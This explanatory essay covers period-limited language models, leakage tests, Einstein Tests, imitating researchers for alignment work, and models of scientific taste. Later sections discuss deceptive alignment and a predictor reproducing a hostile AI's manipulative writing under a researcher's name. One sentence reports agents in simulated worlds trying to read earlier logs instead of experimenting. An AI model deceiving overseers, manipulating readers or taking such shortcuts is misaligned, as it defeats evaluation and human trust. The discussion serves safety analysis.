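*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) finds that an explicit cutoff date works better than a historical setting that only implies one, and that the instruction works better before the question than after it. Telling a model that it is Darwin in Victorian England would therefore work less well than telling it to use nothing from after April 1882. In the same study, training two models to find and explain cutoff violations in candidate answers reduced leakage by an average of 42 percentage points in one model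 and 38 in the other, but the later knowledge was still in the models.

### A model that stops in 1930

Builders of a period-limited model don't need to make it forget later knowledge, because they train it from scratch on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest such models, which has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States.

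At first such a model can only continue a text. Developers usually teach a model to converse with modern example dialogues, but these would also teach it modern facts and a modern idea of what a helpful answer looks like. Talkie's developers went through three stages instead:

1. They made pairs of requests and replies from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias, and fine-tuned talkie on them.
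2. They wrote artificial requests, had talkie answer them, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge which answers followed the instructions best. Training then made answers of that kind more likely. Claude's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.
3. They had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie, selected the good ones, and trained talkie on those.

A modern model therefore influenced the kind of answers talkie learned to give in the second and third stages. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles after the second stage.

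Later facts also got in through the old books. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Library catalogues also contain wrong dates. The developers filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. It also learned details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

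The model talkie had some details of the Second World War, yet when somebody asked it whether another world war was coming, it answered that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A reader would take that answer to mean the model had no information about the later war, so one period-sounding answer is poor evidence that a model is free of later knowledge.

TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, was built under stricter rules. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from its 54 billion tokens of text. When they trained it to answer questions, they required every word of an answer to come from a pre-1913 passage, apart from a short list of grammatical words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions to fit these answers, and people checked them for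 leaks. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself. Modern models still helped select the examples but no longer supplied the wording of the answers.

### Measuring surprise

Researchers check a cutoff by measuring how unexpected a model finds descriptions of later events. The measure, called surprisal, is the same penalty for an unexpected word that fine-tuning reduces, but counted in bits. For a word to which the model gives a probability *p*:

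surprisal = log₂(1/*p*) = −log₂ *p*

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers add up the surprisal of the words in each text and divide by its number of bytes. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte.

Take the phrase "Men walk on the moon", which is 20 bytes long. A model that stops in 1930 might give its words these probabilities:

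| Word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 1/256 | 8 bits |
| walk | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| on | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| the | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| moon | 1/4,096 | 12 bits |

The total is 30 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. A modern model might give the first four words the same probabilities but give "moon" a probability of one quarter. That reduces the total to 20 bits, or 1.0 bit per byte.

Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from The New York Times. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Such a rise could also come from new vocabulary or a change in how people describe events. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a period-limited model of classical Chinese, therefore recommends comparing the rise with results from a control model. Luo and colleagues did so with 2,344 events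 from 1700 to 2025. Surprise was higher in period-limited models for events after their cutoffs, while it stayed comparatively flat in the modern model Llama 3.1 8B.

Individual leaks may still not show up in an average, because a model that scores most of the 1930s as surprising may still be able to name the president. So Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 events and give the year of each. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

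### The cost of leaving text out

An early cutoff excludes most of what people have written, and what remains is often in bad condition. The usual software for converting scanned pages to text makes many errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on text converted this way achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning of the text raised that to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

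Luo and colleagues gave several models the same multiple-choice science questions, for which guessing would score roughly 25%:

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

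The comparison isn't quite fair, because some questions may concern things that nobody knew in 1900. Talkie's developers therefore built a "modern twin", a model with the same design trained on web text with the same amount of computing. The twin did better overall. Removing anachronistic questions roughly halved its lead, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

More old text is available. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than talkie but far behind current general models. Less text is available for an earlier cutoff or another language. For example, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a collection of 3.1 billion words of Polish text from before 1918.

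In return, a builder gets a model with a better feel for the period. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. One scoring method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to an authentic answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions that involved filling a gap in a period text, talkie chose correctly 39.5% of the time and its modern twin 18.2%. Since the two models share a design, the difference must come mostly from their training text.

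When the models had to write their own answers, however, the period-limited ones could not match commercial models. Training talkie to converse may also have made it worse at questions of knowledge and inference, on which the original version scored 44.0% and the conversational version 25.1%. Someone simulating a Victorian naturalist therefore has to choose between a fluent modern model trained on later knowledge and a period-limited one that is worse at writing answers.

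### A period is not a person

Even a perfect model of the texts of 1882 would not be a model of Darwin. Underwood and colleagues ask a model to answer as a type of person, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s, rather than as a named individual. They doubt that a model of a period's texts amounts to a model of the minds behind them, or that it can easily produce text from one particular point of view.

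The model Talkie has no settled identity of its own. For *Who does Talkie say it is?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked it "Who are you?" while turning single neurons, small units inside the model, up or down. Depending on the neuron, its answer was an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen or Rebellion personified.

A period's surviving text also doesn't represent everyone who lived then. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* reports that psychologists warn that elites wrote most of it. Researchers can also mistake a model trained on such text for the people of its time. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants predicted whether talkie, under the name 1930-AI, would call certain situations good or bad. The researchers compared these predictions with talkie's answers, so a correct prediction showed that a participant understood talkie, but not necessarily anyone alive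 in 1930.

To simulate Darwin with a period-limited model, a builder would still have to fine-tune it or supply it with his writings. A cutoff at his death would leave in Mendel's paper and any discussion of it up to then, so the builder would have to remove those too. To test the simulation on the snapdragons, the builder would also have to remove Darwin's own explanation. Since copies tend to drift towards the typical person, this one would probably drift towards a typical Victorian author, which would be less jarring than a Darwin who has read modern genetics but still inaccurate.

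### The Einstein Test

A period-limited model is more promising for testing whether AI can make discoveries, because the model doesn't have to resemble anyone for that. In the Einstein Test, a system receives what people knew before a great discovery, and testers see whether it can make the discovery itself. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes the version that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed at a congress in New Delhi. The system would learn everything people knew up to 1911 and then try to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

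The choice of date matters a great deal. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration, and had predicted that gravity bends light. A complete library from that year would give the system his starting point.

That may have been the hardest part. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models can find patterns and make deductions but have no way to invent new explanations when there is little data. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains his reasoning. Models learn by reducing their prediction errors, and Newton's theory of gravity made hardly any. Its one known failure was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy thinks a system that learns from errors would also have invented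 a planet. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, which is close to what a model with a 1911 cutoff would have to do.

Zahavy's argument is based on how models learn, not on an experiment. The Riemann proof doesn't refute it, because Riemann had already stated the claim to be proved. An Einstein Test with an earlier cutoff would be better evidence, provided the testers didn't give away the answer. For example, a tester who asks a system to explain why everyone measures the same speed of light has told it which fact to take as basic.

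Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis is an early attempt. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions it as a recent trial of Hassabis's idea but still treats success as hypothetical. One of the models available for such work, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text ending just before Einstein published special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time. It has 3.29 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-1900, which did no better than guessing on the harder science questions. If a model like that failed to find relativity, the failure would be very weak evidence about whether AI can have such insights. GPT-1905's training text is also in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he read wrote in German.

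Hassabis's test won't work on Talkie because general relativity was well known by 1930. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. So far they have tested whether models trained on the same historical text can write computer programs after seeing a few examples. The models succeeded only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is much simpler than discovering general relativity, but it suggests some grasp of how to reverse an operation.

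Other researchers avoid the need for old text. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms, although a modern model might still recognise the structure of a famous problem. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), an AI agent releases test particles in an invented world, watches how they move and tries to work out the law that governs them. No textbook contains the law, so even the strongest current models can take part.

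Information can leak in invented worlds too. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, ran agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. When old logs or shared folders were visible, the agents sometimes tried to look through earlier attempts instead of experimenting.

### Einstein's path as a program

All these tests judge a system by what it finds, whereas *How are scientific concepts birthed?* focuses on how a discovery is made. It turns the historian John Norton's reconstruction of how Einstein may have arrived at the relativity of time into rules that a computer can apply.

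The path begins with the physicist Hendrik Lorentz, who had replaced ordinary time *t* with a "local time" to describe light for a moving observer:

*t*′ = *t* − *ux*/*c*²

Here *u* is the observer's speed, *x* is the position along the direction of motion, and *c* is the speed of light. Lorentz considered local time a useful fiction, but putting it into the equation for starlight reaching the moving Earth tilts the light wave by an angle of about *u*/*c*. Astronomers do observe this tilt, which they call stellar aberration.

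The program attaches labels to these expressions and uses rules to pass the labels between them. Local time starts with the label "artificial", and one rule passes this label to anything derived from it, including the tilted wave. The wave also gets the label "empirical" from observation, and another rule lets it keep both. A final rule works backwards from the wave to the local time that produced it, making local time partly empirical too. Since local time depends on the observer's speed, time itself could be relative.

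The researchers then used three computer methods to search for this eight-step sequence and averaged the results over 150 runs. With hints that narrowed the search, a method based on probabilities did best. Without the hints, that method and simply trying one sequence after another rarely succeeded, but a version guided by a neural network did much better.

The researchers built hindsight into the program by supplying the rules, the starting point and the destination, so a successful search doesn't show that a computer could have discovered relativity. The program does give an explicit account of the reasoning, which an Einstein Test can't provide, because a system might pass the test with reasoning that Einstein never used. But Norton argues only that the reasoning in the program could have led Einstein to relative time, so the program may match a historian's reconstruction better than it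 matches Einstein's actual reasoning.

The backward rule can also fail, because a false assumption can have true consequences. Darwin's competing tendencies accounted for the return of the peloric snapdragons, which he did observe, so under this rule the tendencies would have counted as partly real.

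## Asking for work the expert never did

In an Einstein Test, a system has to find something its testers already know, but people who consult a simulated scientist usually want something nobody knows yet, such as a new theory or the next experiment to run. The expert never did that work, so the system can't copy it and testers can't check the answer against it.

Alignment researchers have thought hard about asking simulated experts for new work, because they want a lot of work that hasn't been done yet. Someone could fine-tune a model on all of a researcher's writing, as in the proposal to start with MIRI, then give it the heading of an essay by that researcher dated 2050 and let it write the rest.

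The case for trying this is that a model that writes what the researchers would have written does no worse than they would have done, and may finish far sooner. Matching people's writing is also a clearer training goal than being good, and a model that succeeded would have roughly the same intentions as the people it copied. One critic expects little from the plan but still thinks it is better than the other simple ideas for solving alignment, and would try it if very powerful AI arrived next month.

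This assumes that training produces an honest imitator. Some researchers fear deceptive alignment, in which a model has aims of its own and behaves well only until it can pursue them. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) disputes this and five other arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could drive humanity extinct. But even an honest imitator can fail here, because a language model learns to imitate documents, and the plan requires it to imitate a researcher.

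### Why a prompt can't move the researcher

In the ideal version of the plan, the copied mind would work for decades in a quiet office, in a world where no AI ever takes over. Prompting a language model can't create that setting. A prompt only narrows down which document the model is continuing, and people in our world wrote every document it learned from.

Suppose a user asks for the paper on snapdragons that Darwin would have published in 1890 if he had lived. Any real document presented as that paper was written by someone else, most likely a modern writer imagining him. A model that writes like that writer has predicted the text well, but the user hasn't learned what Darwin would have thought.

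Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give an example of this problem with GPT-3.5 in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They gave the model the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution, which was a sensible prediction of what an article with that title would contain. When they changed the heading to that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what the report would cover. The new heading made a document claiming a solution more likely, but the passage contained no solution.

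Future dates didn't work well either. Even when told to write from a later year, GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. One version accepted newspaper articles with earlier dates but often judged the same articles fake when they were dated after 2022. It sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues think, without much confidence, that the model treated text about the future as fiction.

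Training a model on many novels set in worlds unlike ours doesn't show that it can write as if from another world, because the novelists all lived in this one. Their books describe what people here imagine, and if people here could imagine the research of a safer world in enough detail, they wouldn't need the model. Asking for an essay by someone who has worked for thirty years in a stable, friendly institute has the same weakness.

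Getting the model to simulate a different world would require changing its internals so that it treats a false statement as true and works out the consequences. Researchers have had some success with this for simple facts. It is much harder to specify a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI and the alignment problem gets solved.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* considers using about ten rounds of additional training to make an AI act exactly as a given alignment researcher would. The AI would then have to keep acting like the researcher in situations unlike any it had trained on. New research consists of such situations, and every result the AI obtains takes it further from anything the researcher has written about.

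### When the likeliest author is an AI

A model that did predict the future accurately would create a worse problem. By 2050, AI systems may write most research, and some may be hostile to people. A correct prediction of an essay from 2050 could then reproduce what a hostile AI would publish under the researcher's name, including anything it would write to manipulate readers today.

The problem can arise without a future date, because very good work is itself evidence about who or what wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose players would almost certainly have been human in 1990 but computers by 2022. Similarly, the better the research a user asks for, the less likely it is that a person wrote it.

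Let *a* be the probability, in the model's estimation, that a hostile AI far cleverer than people already exists. Assume that such an AI could produce whatever text the user asks for. Let *h* be the probability that people would produce the text if there were no such AI. Then:

chance that the AI wrote it = *a* ÷ [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*]

If *a* is 1 in 1,000, an invented figure, the result depends on how much the user asks for:

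| Chance that people would write it (*h*) | Chance that the AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A model asked for a modest advance would almost always predict human work, but if asked for a complete solution to alignment by next year, it would almost always predict an AI's work. Taking its advice would then be dangerous even if the model were no cleverer than a person, because it would be predicting what a hostile AI would say.

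The method therefore works best when hostile AI is unlikely, since *a* is then small and users can ask for a lot, but that is also when people need the method least. If hostile AI is likely, the predicted research is likely to come from the systems that the research is supposed to make safe.

There is only slight evidence that real models behave this way. An article GPT-3.5 generated about the future of AI ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. Hubinger and colleagues found this worrying, but note that the model may have been trained to call itself an AI in a later stage of training. They are also unsure how well the idea of a pure predictor fits models further trained on human ratings, as nearly all models now in use are.

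### How much help imitation can give

The critic of the plan measures how much help people need in bits. If the chance of a good outcome is *p*, then:

bits needed = log₂(1/*p*)

Each bit doubles the chance. If the model estimates that humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, people need 5 bits, because doubling 1/32 five times gives 1. If the chance is one in a million, they need about 20 bits.

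At 5 bits, a world in which things go well may still be fairly ordinary, with researchers who solve the problem in time. At 20 bits, most of the ways to avoid a takeover would probably be freak events that are about as unlikely, such as an asteroid strike or a war that destroys civilisation first. If somebody made the model assume that no AI takes over and asked for an essay from 2050, it might predict that nobody was left to write one. The critic thinks imitation can supply only a few bits for this reason, and also because the model might produce a hostile AI's work and because it is hard to predict anything so far from the record.

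Bits are a poor measure of difficulty, though. Anyone who specifies sun or rain for each of twenty days, with even odds each day, has also picked out about one possibility in a million. A model can easily write about that weather, because each day is ordinary. The reader who raised this point suggested that a user could get a safer world by describing a run of ordinary weather that would change the turnout in a few key districts and elect politicians who favour strict limits on AI. But the model might treat very convenient weather as evidence that an AI was controlling it. Similarly, ten coins that all show heads are a 1 in 1,024 accident, unless somebody laid them out that way. So a request for many bits is risky mainly when a clever agent could have arranged what the user describes.

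### Staying close to the present

Several readers replied that thousands of copies of today's researchers could work on today's questions, so nobody has to ask for an essay from 2050. The copies could quickly produce ideas, criticise them and pass the promising ones to people. Each copy would stay close to the researcher's recorded work, and the benefit would come from having many copies.

Running a simulation many times can increase the risk that at least one run predicts a hostile AI. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 2,000 runs does is about 86%. But the runs may not be independent. If the model already predicts with certainty whether hostile AI exists, either all the runs will be safe or none will, and adding more makes no difference. Hubinger and colleagues prefer many short runs to one long one despite the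 risk from repetition.

For problems that can't be split into short pieces, another reader proposed restarting the copy. The simulated researcher would wake up on the same morning each time, with no memory of the earlier days but a written record of all the work done on them. A thousand restarts would add up to almost three years of research, but the model would never have to predict more than one day of the world's future at a time.

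Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a model's output back in like this. The restarts avoid a distant date, but they require the model to continue a document in which three years of new research notes appear overnight, which doesn't happen in the real world. The most likely explanation is that an AI wrote the notes. That explanation would be correct, but the model might then predict more writing by an AI, and that AI might not be friendly.

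The living researcher could answer some of the same questions from time to time, so that people could see whether the copy's answers still matched. This would catch a copy that had started giving opinions the researcher finds absurd. It is less likely to catch a mistake that the researcher would also make.

Hubinger and colleagues consider changing the model as well as the request. Training only on text from before powerful AI existed would lower the model's estimate of *a*. Period-limited models use the same approach and have the same drawback. Another approach is to accept only proofs that a computer can check. That suits mathematics, as with the Riemann proof, but little of the other work people want from a powerful AI takes that form. They also consider describing a world in which a nuclear war has set back computing but some alignment researchers have survived and can work in peace.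 A user might get decades of research from such a world, provided the model assigned the war a higher probability than a hostile AI faking the evidence for it.

How people use a copy could also affect it. In one example, somebody runs a company by simulating an interview with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize from the questions that his answers were running a company, and it isn't clear how he would react. A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. If investors trust a model's forecast that shares will fall, they will sell, and the shares will fall.

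Hubinger and colleagues' most practical advice is to ask for less. A user would list requests from modest to ambitious, work down the list, and stop when the answers stop improving, because an ambitious request that the model can't fulfil adds risk with no benefit. The critic similarly suggests starting with dates in the near future and reading each answer before asking for the next. Hubinger and colleagues think that this, done carefully, could be the safest known way to get work from a model at or slightly above human level. They don't expect it to work for anything beyond what some group of people could have done.

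### Can a model learn which ideas matter?

A simulated expert could help researchers choose which of their existing ideas to pursue, even if it never wrote any future papers. This kind of research taste is easier to study because journal decisions and citation counts provide evidence of which papers scientists valued.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two papers had more citations. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and about the same time, one of which had many more citations. The model read both papers' titles and abstracts, reasoned in writing and chose one. They rewarded it during training when it was right.

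The researchers showed each pair of papers twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%, and from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after the training papers. Training also helped when both papers had links to the same professor, so the model wasn't relying only on famous names or universities. Training on computer science papers alone raised its physics score from 64.4% to 70.9%.

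But GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model got 11 more pairs right out of 1,000. A strong general model already has most of the knowledge this training could provide about which papers become popular.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. The second model reads a recent paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares every idea with every other. Each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

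reward = comparisons won ÷ (number of ideas − 1)

An idea that beats three of the four others scores 0.75, and training makes ideas like it more common. When three general models voted on which idea had more potential, they chose the trained model's ideas over its untrained version's 81.5% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, the figure was 73.0%. So most of the improvement came from training the model to satisfy a language-model judge, and training that judge on citations added 8.5 points. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the study doesn't show whether *p* from the battery example, the share of ideas that succeed, went up.

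In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to citations as a measure of taste because citations build up over years, depend partly on a journal's prestige and an author's connections, and aren't available to anyone deciding whether to pursue an idea. The researchers instead used the journal that published each paper. They reduced papers in eight social sciences to short pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. A model then had to identify which of four journal tiers had published each paper.

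Fine-tuning on a few thousand pitches per field was enough to beat guessing everywhere, with the best models scoring from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the researchers also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

| Who judged the management pitches | Right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models, on average | 31.1% |
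| Individual experts, on average | 36.2% |
| Experts' majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority vote is less impressive than it sounds. Each pitch had about three expert ratings, and the researchers left out the 31 of 120 pitches with tied votes. Editors also normally see the methods and results, which help determine where a paper is published.

The general models did badly partly because they drew the lines between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the lowest tier. When asked which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning 76.0%, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 84.3%. So general models can rank ideas quite well, and much of what models learned from fine-tuning was how strict to be.

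The fine-tuned models were most useful when they were confident. On the 10% of pitches where their confidence was highest, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across the eight fields. A laboratory or journal could use such a model to sort the clear cases and leave the rest to people.

A model that Gong and colleagues trained to reason before answering scored 40.3% in management, well below the models that learned to give the tier directly. This fits Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. Like the experiment with mathematics tutors, it suggests that builders may do better training models on an expert's verdicts on hundreds of ideas than on a few essays in which the expert explains their reasoning.

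### One expert's taste or the field's

Both studies trained models on the combined choices of many people. Gong and colleagues found that individual experts hardly agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to, although they roughly agreed on which pitches were better. A typical editor put 36.2% of pitches in the right tier, so a perfect copy of that editor would also score 36.2%. The model that scored 59.2% had learned something the field does collectively but few members can do alone. That model may be more useful than a copy of an editor, but its success isn't evidence that anyone can make such a copy.

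Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, come closer to the judgement of particular people. They took 19 recent machine-learning papers and made 80 pairs of possible next steps. In each pair, one step was the recommendation in the paper itself and the other came from a similar paper. Models read the project's goal and results, then chose between the two steps. For example, one project trained AI agents to search biomedical papers, and its authors wanted to give the agents tools that scientists use, such as ways to follow citations. The alternative was to have human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions.

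Each model again saw each pair in both orders, so guessing would pick the authors' step both times in 25% of pairs. The eight models did so in 45.0% (Llama 4 Maverick) to 67.5% (Gemini 3 Pro) of pairs, and chose the alternative both times in another 15.0% to 36.2%. A simple program that always chose the step closer in meaning to the project description would have beaten all of them, matching the authors in 80% of pairs.

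The alternative may sometimes have been the better idea, and Trehan and Chopra don't count choosing it as a mistake. Ten people who tried some of the pairs picked the authors' step 61.1% of the time, but each saw a pair in only one order, so guessing would have scored 50%. Most of them had a bachelor's degree and a few years' experience, so their results don't show how well an expert would do.

The most informative result for simulated experts comes from a follow-up on 157 cases in which a model had firmly chosen the alternative to the step the project's own researchers took. When asked to predict which step those researchers would choose, the model kept its choice in 114 cases, became inconsistent in 32, and switched to the researchers' step in only 11. Claude Opus 4.5 made one of those switches, on a project that built a team of AI agents for scientists. It had first chosen to make the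 agents more reliable over long tasks, but when asked to predict the researchers' choice, it picked the step that would address the weakest result they had reported.

The models had no information about these researchers beyond one project. More history might not have helped much, since Gu and colleagues found that earlier papers on other topics barely improved a model's proposals. The models also tended to share preferences that the simulated researchers didn't have. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models firmly chose the alternative. If a laboratory simulates one expert on several models and they agree, the agreement may reflect the models' shared preferences more than the expert's judgment.

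### The expert whom nobody followed

Training on a field's choices works worst for scientists whom the field ignored. Mendel's paper on peas attracted very little attention until 1900, sixteen years after his death. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations over all future years, which in theory would reflect the importance of Mendel's work. But they can count only the citations that exist so far.

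Suppose one paper gets 10 citations a year for five years and then none. Another gets one a year for thirty years, then 50 a year after somebody sees its importance. The first leads by 50 to 5 after five years, but the second leads by 530 to 50 after forty. A judge trained on the early count would rate papers like the first more highly. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at the start, and suggest modelling how citations change over time. That might help with papers that were slow to catch on, but the data can't distinguish a paper that hasn't been noticed yet from one that never will be.

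Journal tiers have a similar problem, because a good idea in an obscure journal counts as weak and an idea that every journal rejected isn't in the data at all. Standards also change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management papers from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on pitches from 2025. It scored 46.7%, while the same model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The model trained on older papers also put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier.

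A judge of this kind could do real damage if it were used to filter a simulated expert's ideas. Suppose a good copy of Mendel, set in his own time, proposes a hundred experiments, and a judge trained on what botanists of the 1860s cited and published picks the ten most promising. It would probably favour the experiments that other botanists would have proposed and discard the ones that made Mendel worth copying. Training the copy on the judge's verdicts, as Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker, would also teach it to stop proposing them.

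Leaving the judge out would let through many bad experiments along with the good ones it would have removed, because most ideas that a field ignores deserve to be ignored. To keep Mendel's taste, the builder would have to learn it from Mendel's own choices, including the crosses he considered and decided not to make. Any notes he kept about those rejected crosses were probably among the papers his successor burned.

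## Whether a faithful copy gives correct answers

Even if a builder learned Mendel's taste from his choices, the copy would be wrong wherever Mendel was wrong. Psychologists faced the same problem decades before language models existed, when they began to copy experts from records of their judgements. Each copy was only a one-line formula, yet the copies were often more accurate than the experts.

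### A formula that beats its own expert

To copy a tutor who rates university applicants, a psychologist writes down what the tutor sees as numbers, then finds the weights that best reproduce the tutor's ratings:

predicted rating = *a* × test score + *b* × grades + *c* × references

For this, the psychologist needs only the tutor's past ratings, not a record of how the applicants turned out. The weights describe the tutor's policy, and the formula can then rate new applicants in the tutor's place.

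Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had seen 11 questionnaire scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated the patients from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the psychologists and the formulas with the patients' actual diagnoses, which were either psychosis or neurosis. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation to the diagnoses and 1 means a perfect one:

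| | Psychologist | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Goldberg found that 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate than their psychologists.

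The formulas were more accurate because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or bored may rate the same scores differently on Friday than on Monday, and those fluctuations can only reduce accuracy. The formula applies the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores without the fluctuations. Averaging the ratings of 29 psychologists had already removed most of the fluctuations, so a formula fitted to the average did no better than the average itself.

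The gain was small, though, and the formulas' diagnoses were still poor. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. Goldberg proposed copying experts only where there are too few reliable outcomes to fit a formula to them directly. Anyone who consults a simulated expert about an open question is in the same situation.

### The lens model

An equation called the lens model shows when a formula will beat its expert. It breaks the expert's accuracy into four parts:

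expert's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *R*ₑ is how well the best formula of this kind can predict the truth.
- *R*ₛ is how well a formula fitted to the expert reproduces the expert's judgements.
- *G* is how closely those two formulas agree, so it is high if the expert gives each piece of evidence about the right weight.
- *C* is the correlation between what the formulas miss in the truth and what they miss in the expert's judgements. It is high if the expert knows something that a formula can't express, for example that two symptoms matter only in combination.

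The accuracy of the formula fitted to the expert is simply *G* × *R*ₑ. Take an expert with *G* = 0.9, *R*ₑ = 0.6, *R*ₛ = 0.7 and no extra knowledge, so that *C* = 0:

expert's accuracy = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

formula's accuracy = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The formula's likeness to the expert, *R*ₛ, is 0.7, and its accuracy is 0.54. A perfect copy of the expert would have a likeness of 1 but an accuracy of 0.378, so it would give worse advice than the formula.

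This stops being true when enough of the expert's knowledge is missing from the formula. With the same values for the other parts, the expert is more accurate than the formula once *C* is above about 0.28. At *C* = 0.4, the expert's accuracy is 0.61, against 0.54 for the formula. Goldberg's psychologists averaged only 0.08 on *C*, although the traditional view in their profession was that complicated patterns in the scores were the key to the diagnosis.

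A formula also can't improve on an expert who weighs the evidence the wrong way round. If *G* is −0.5 and the rest of the first example stays the same, the expert's accuracy is −0.21 and the formula's is −0.30, because it repeats the expert's mistake every time. Darwin's low opinion of either-or differences was a mistake of this kind. It was part of his policy, so applying that policy more consistently would not have brought him closer to Mendel's laws.

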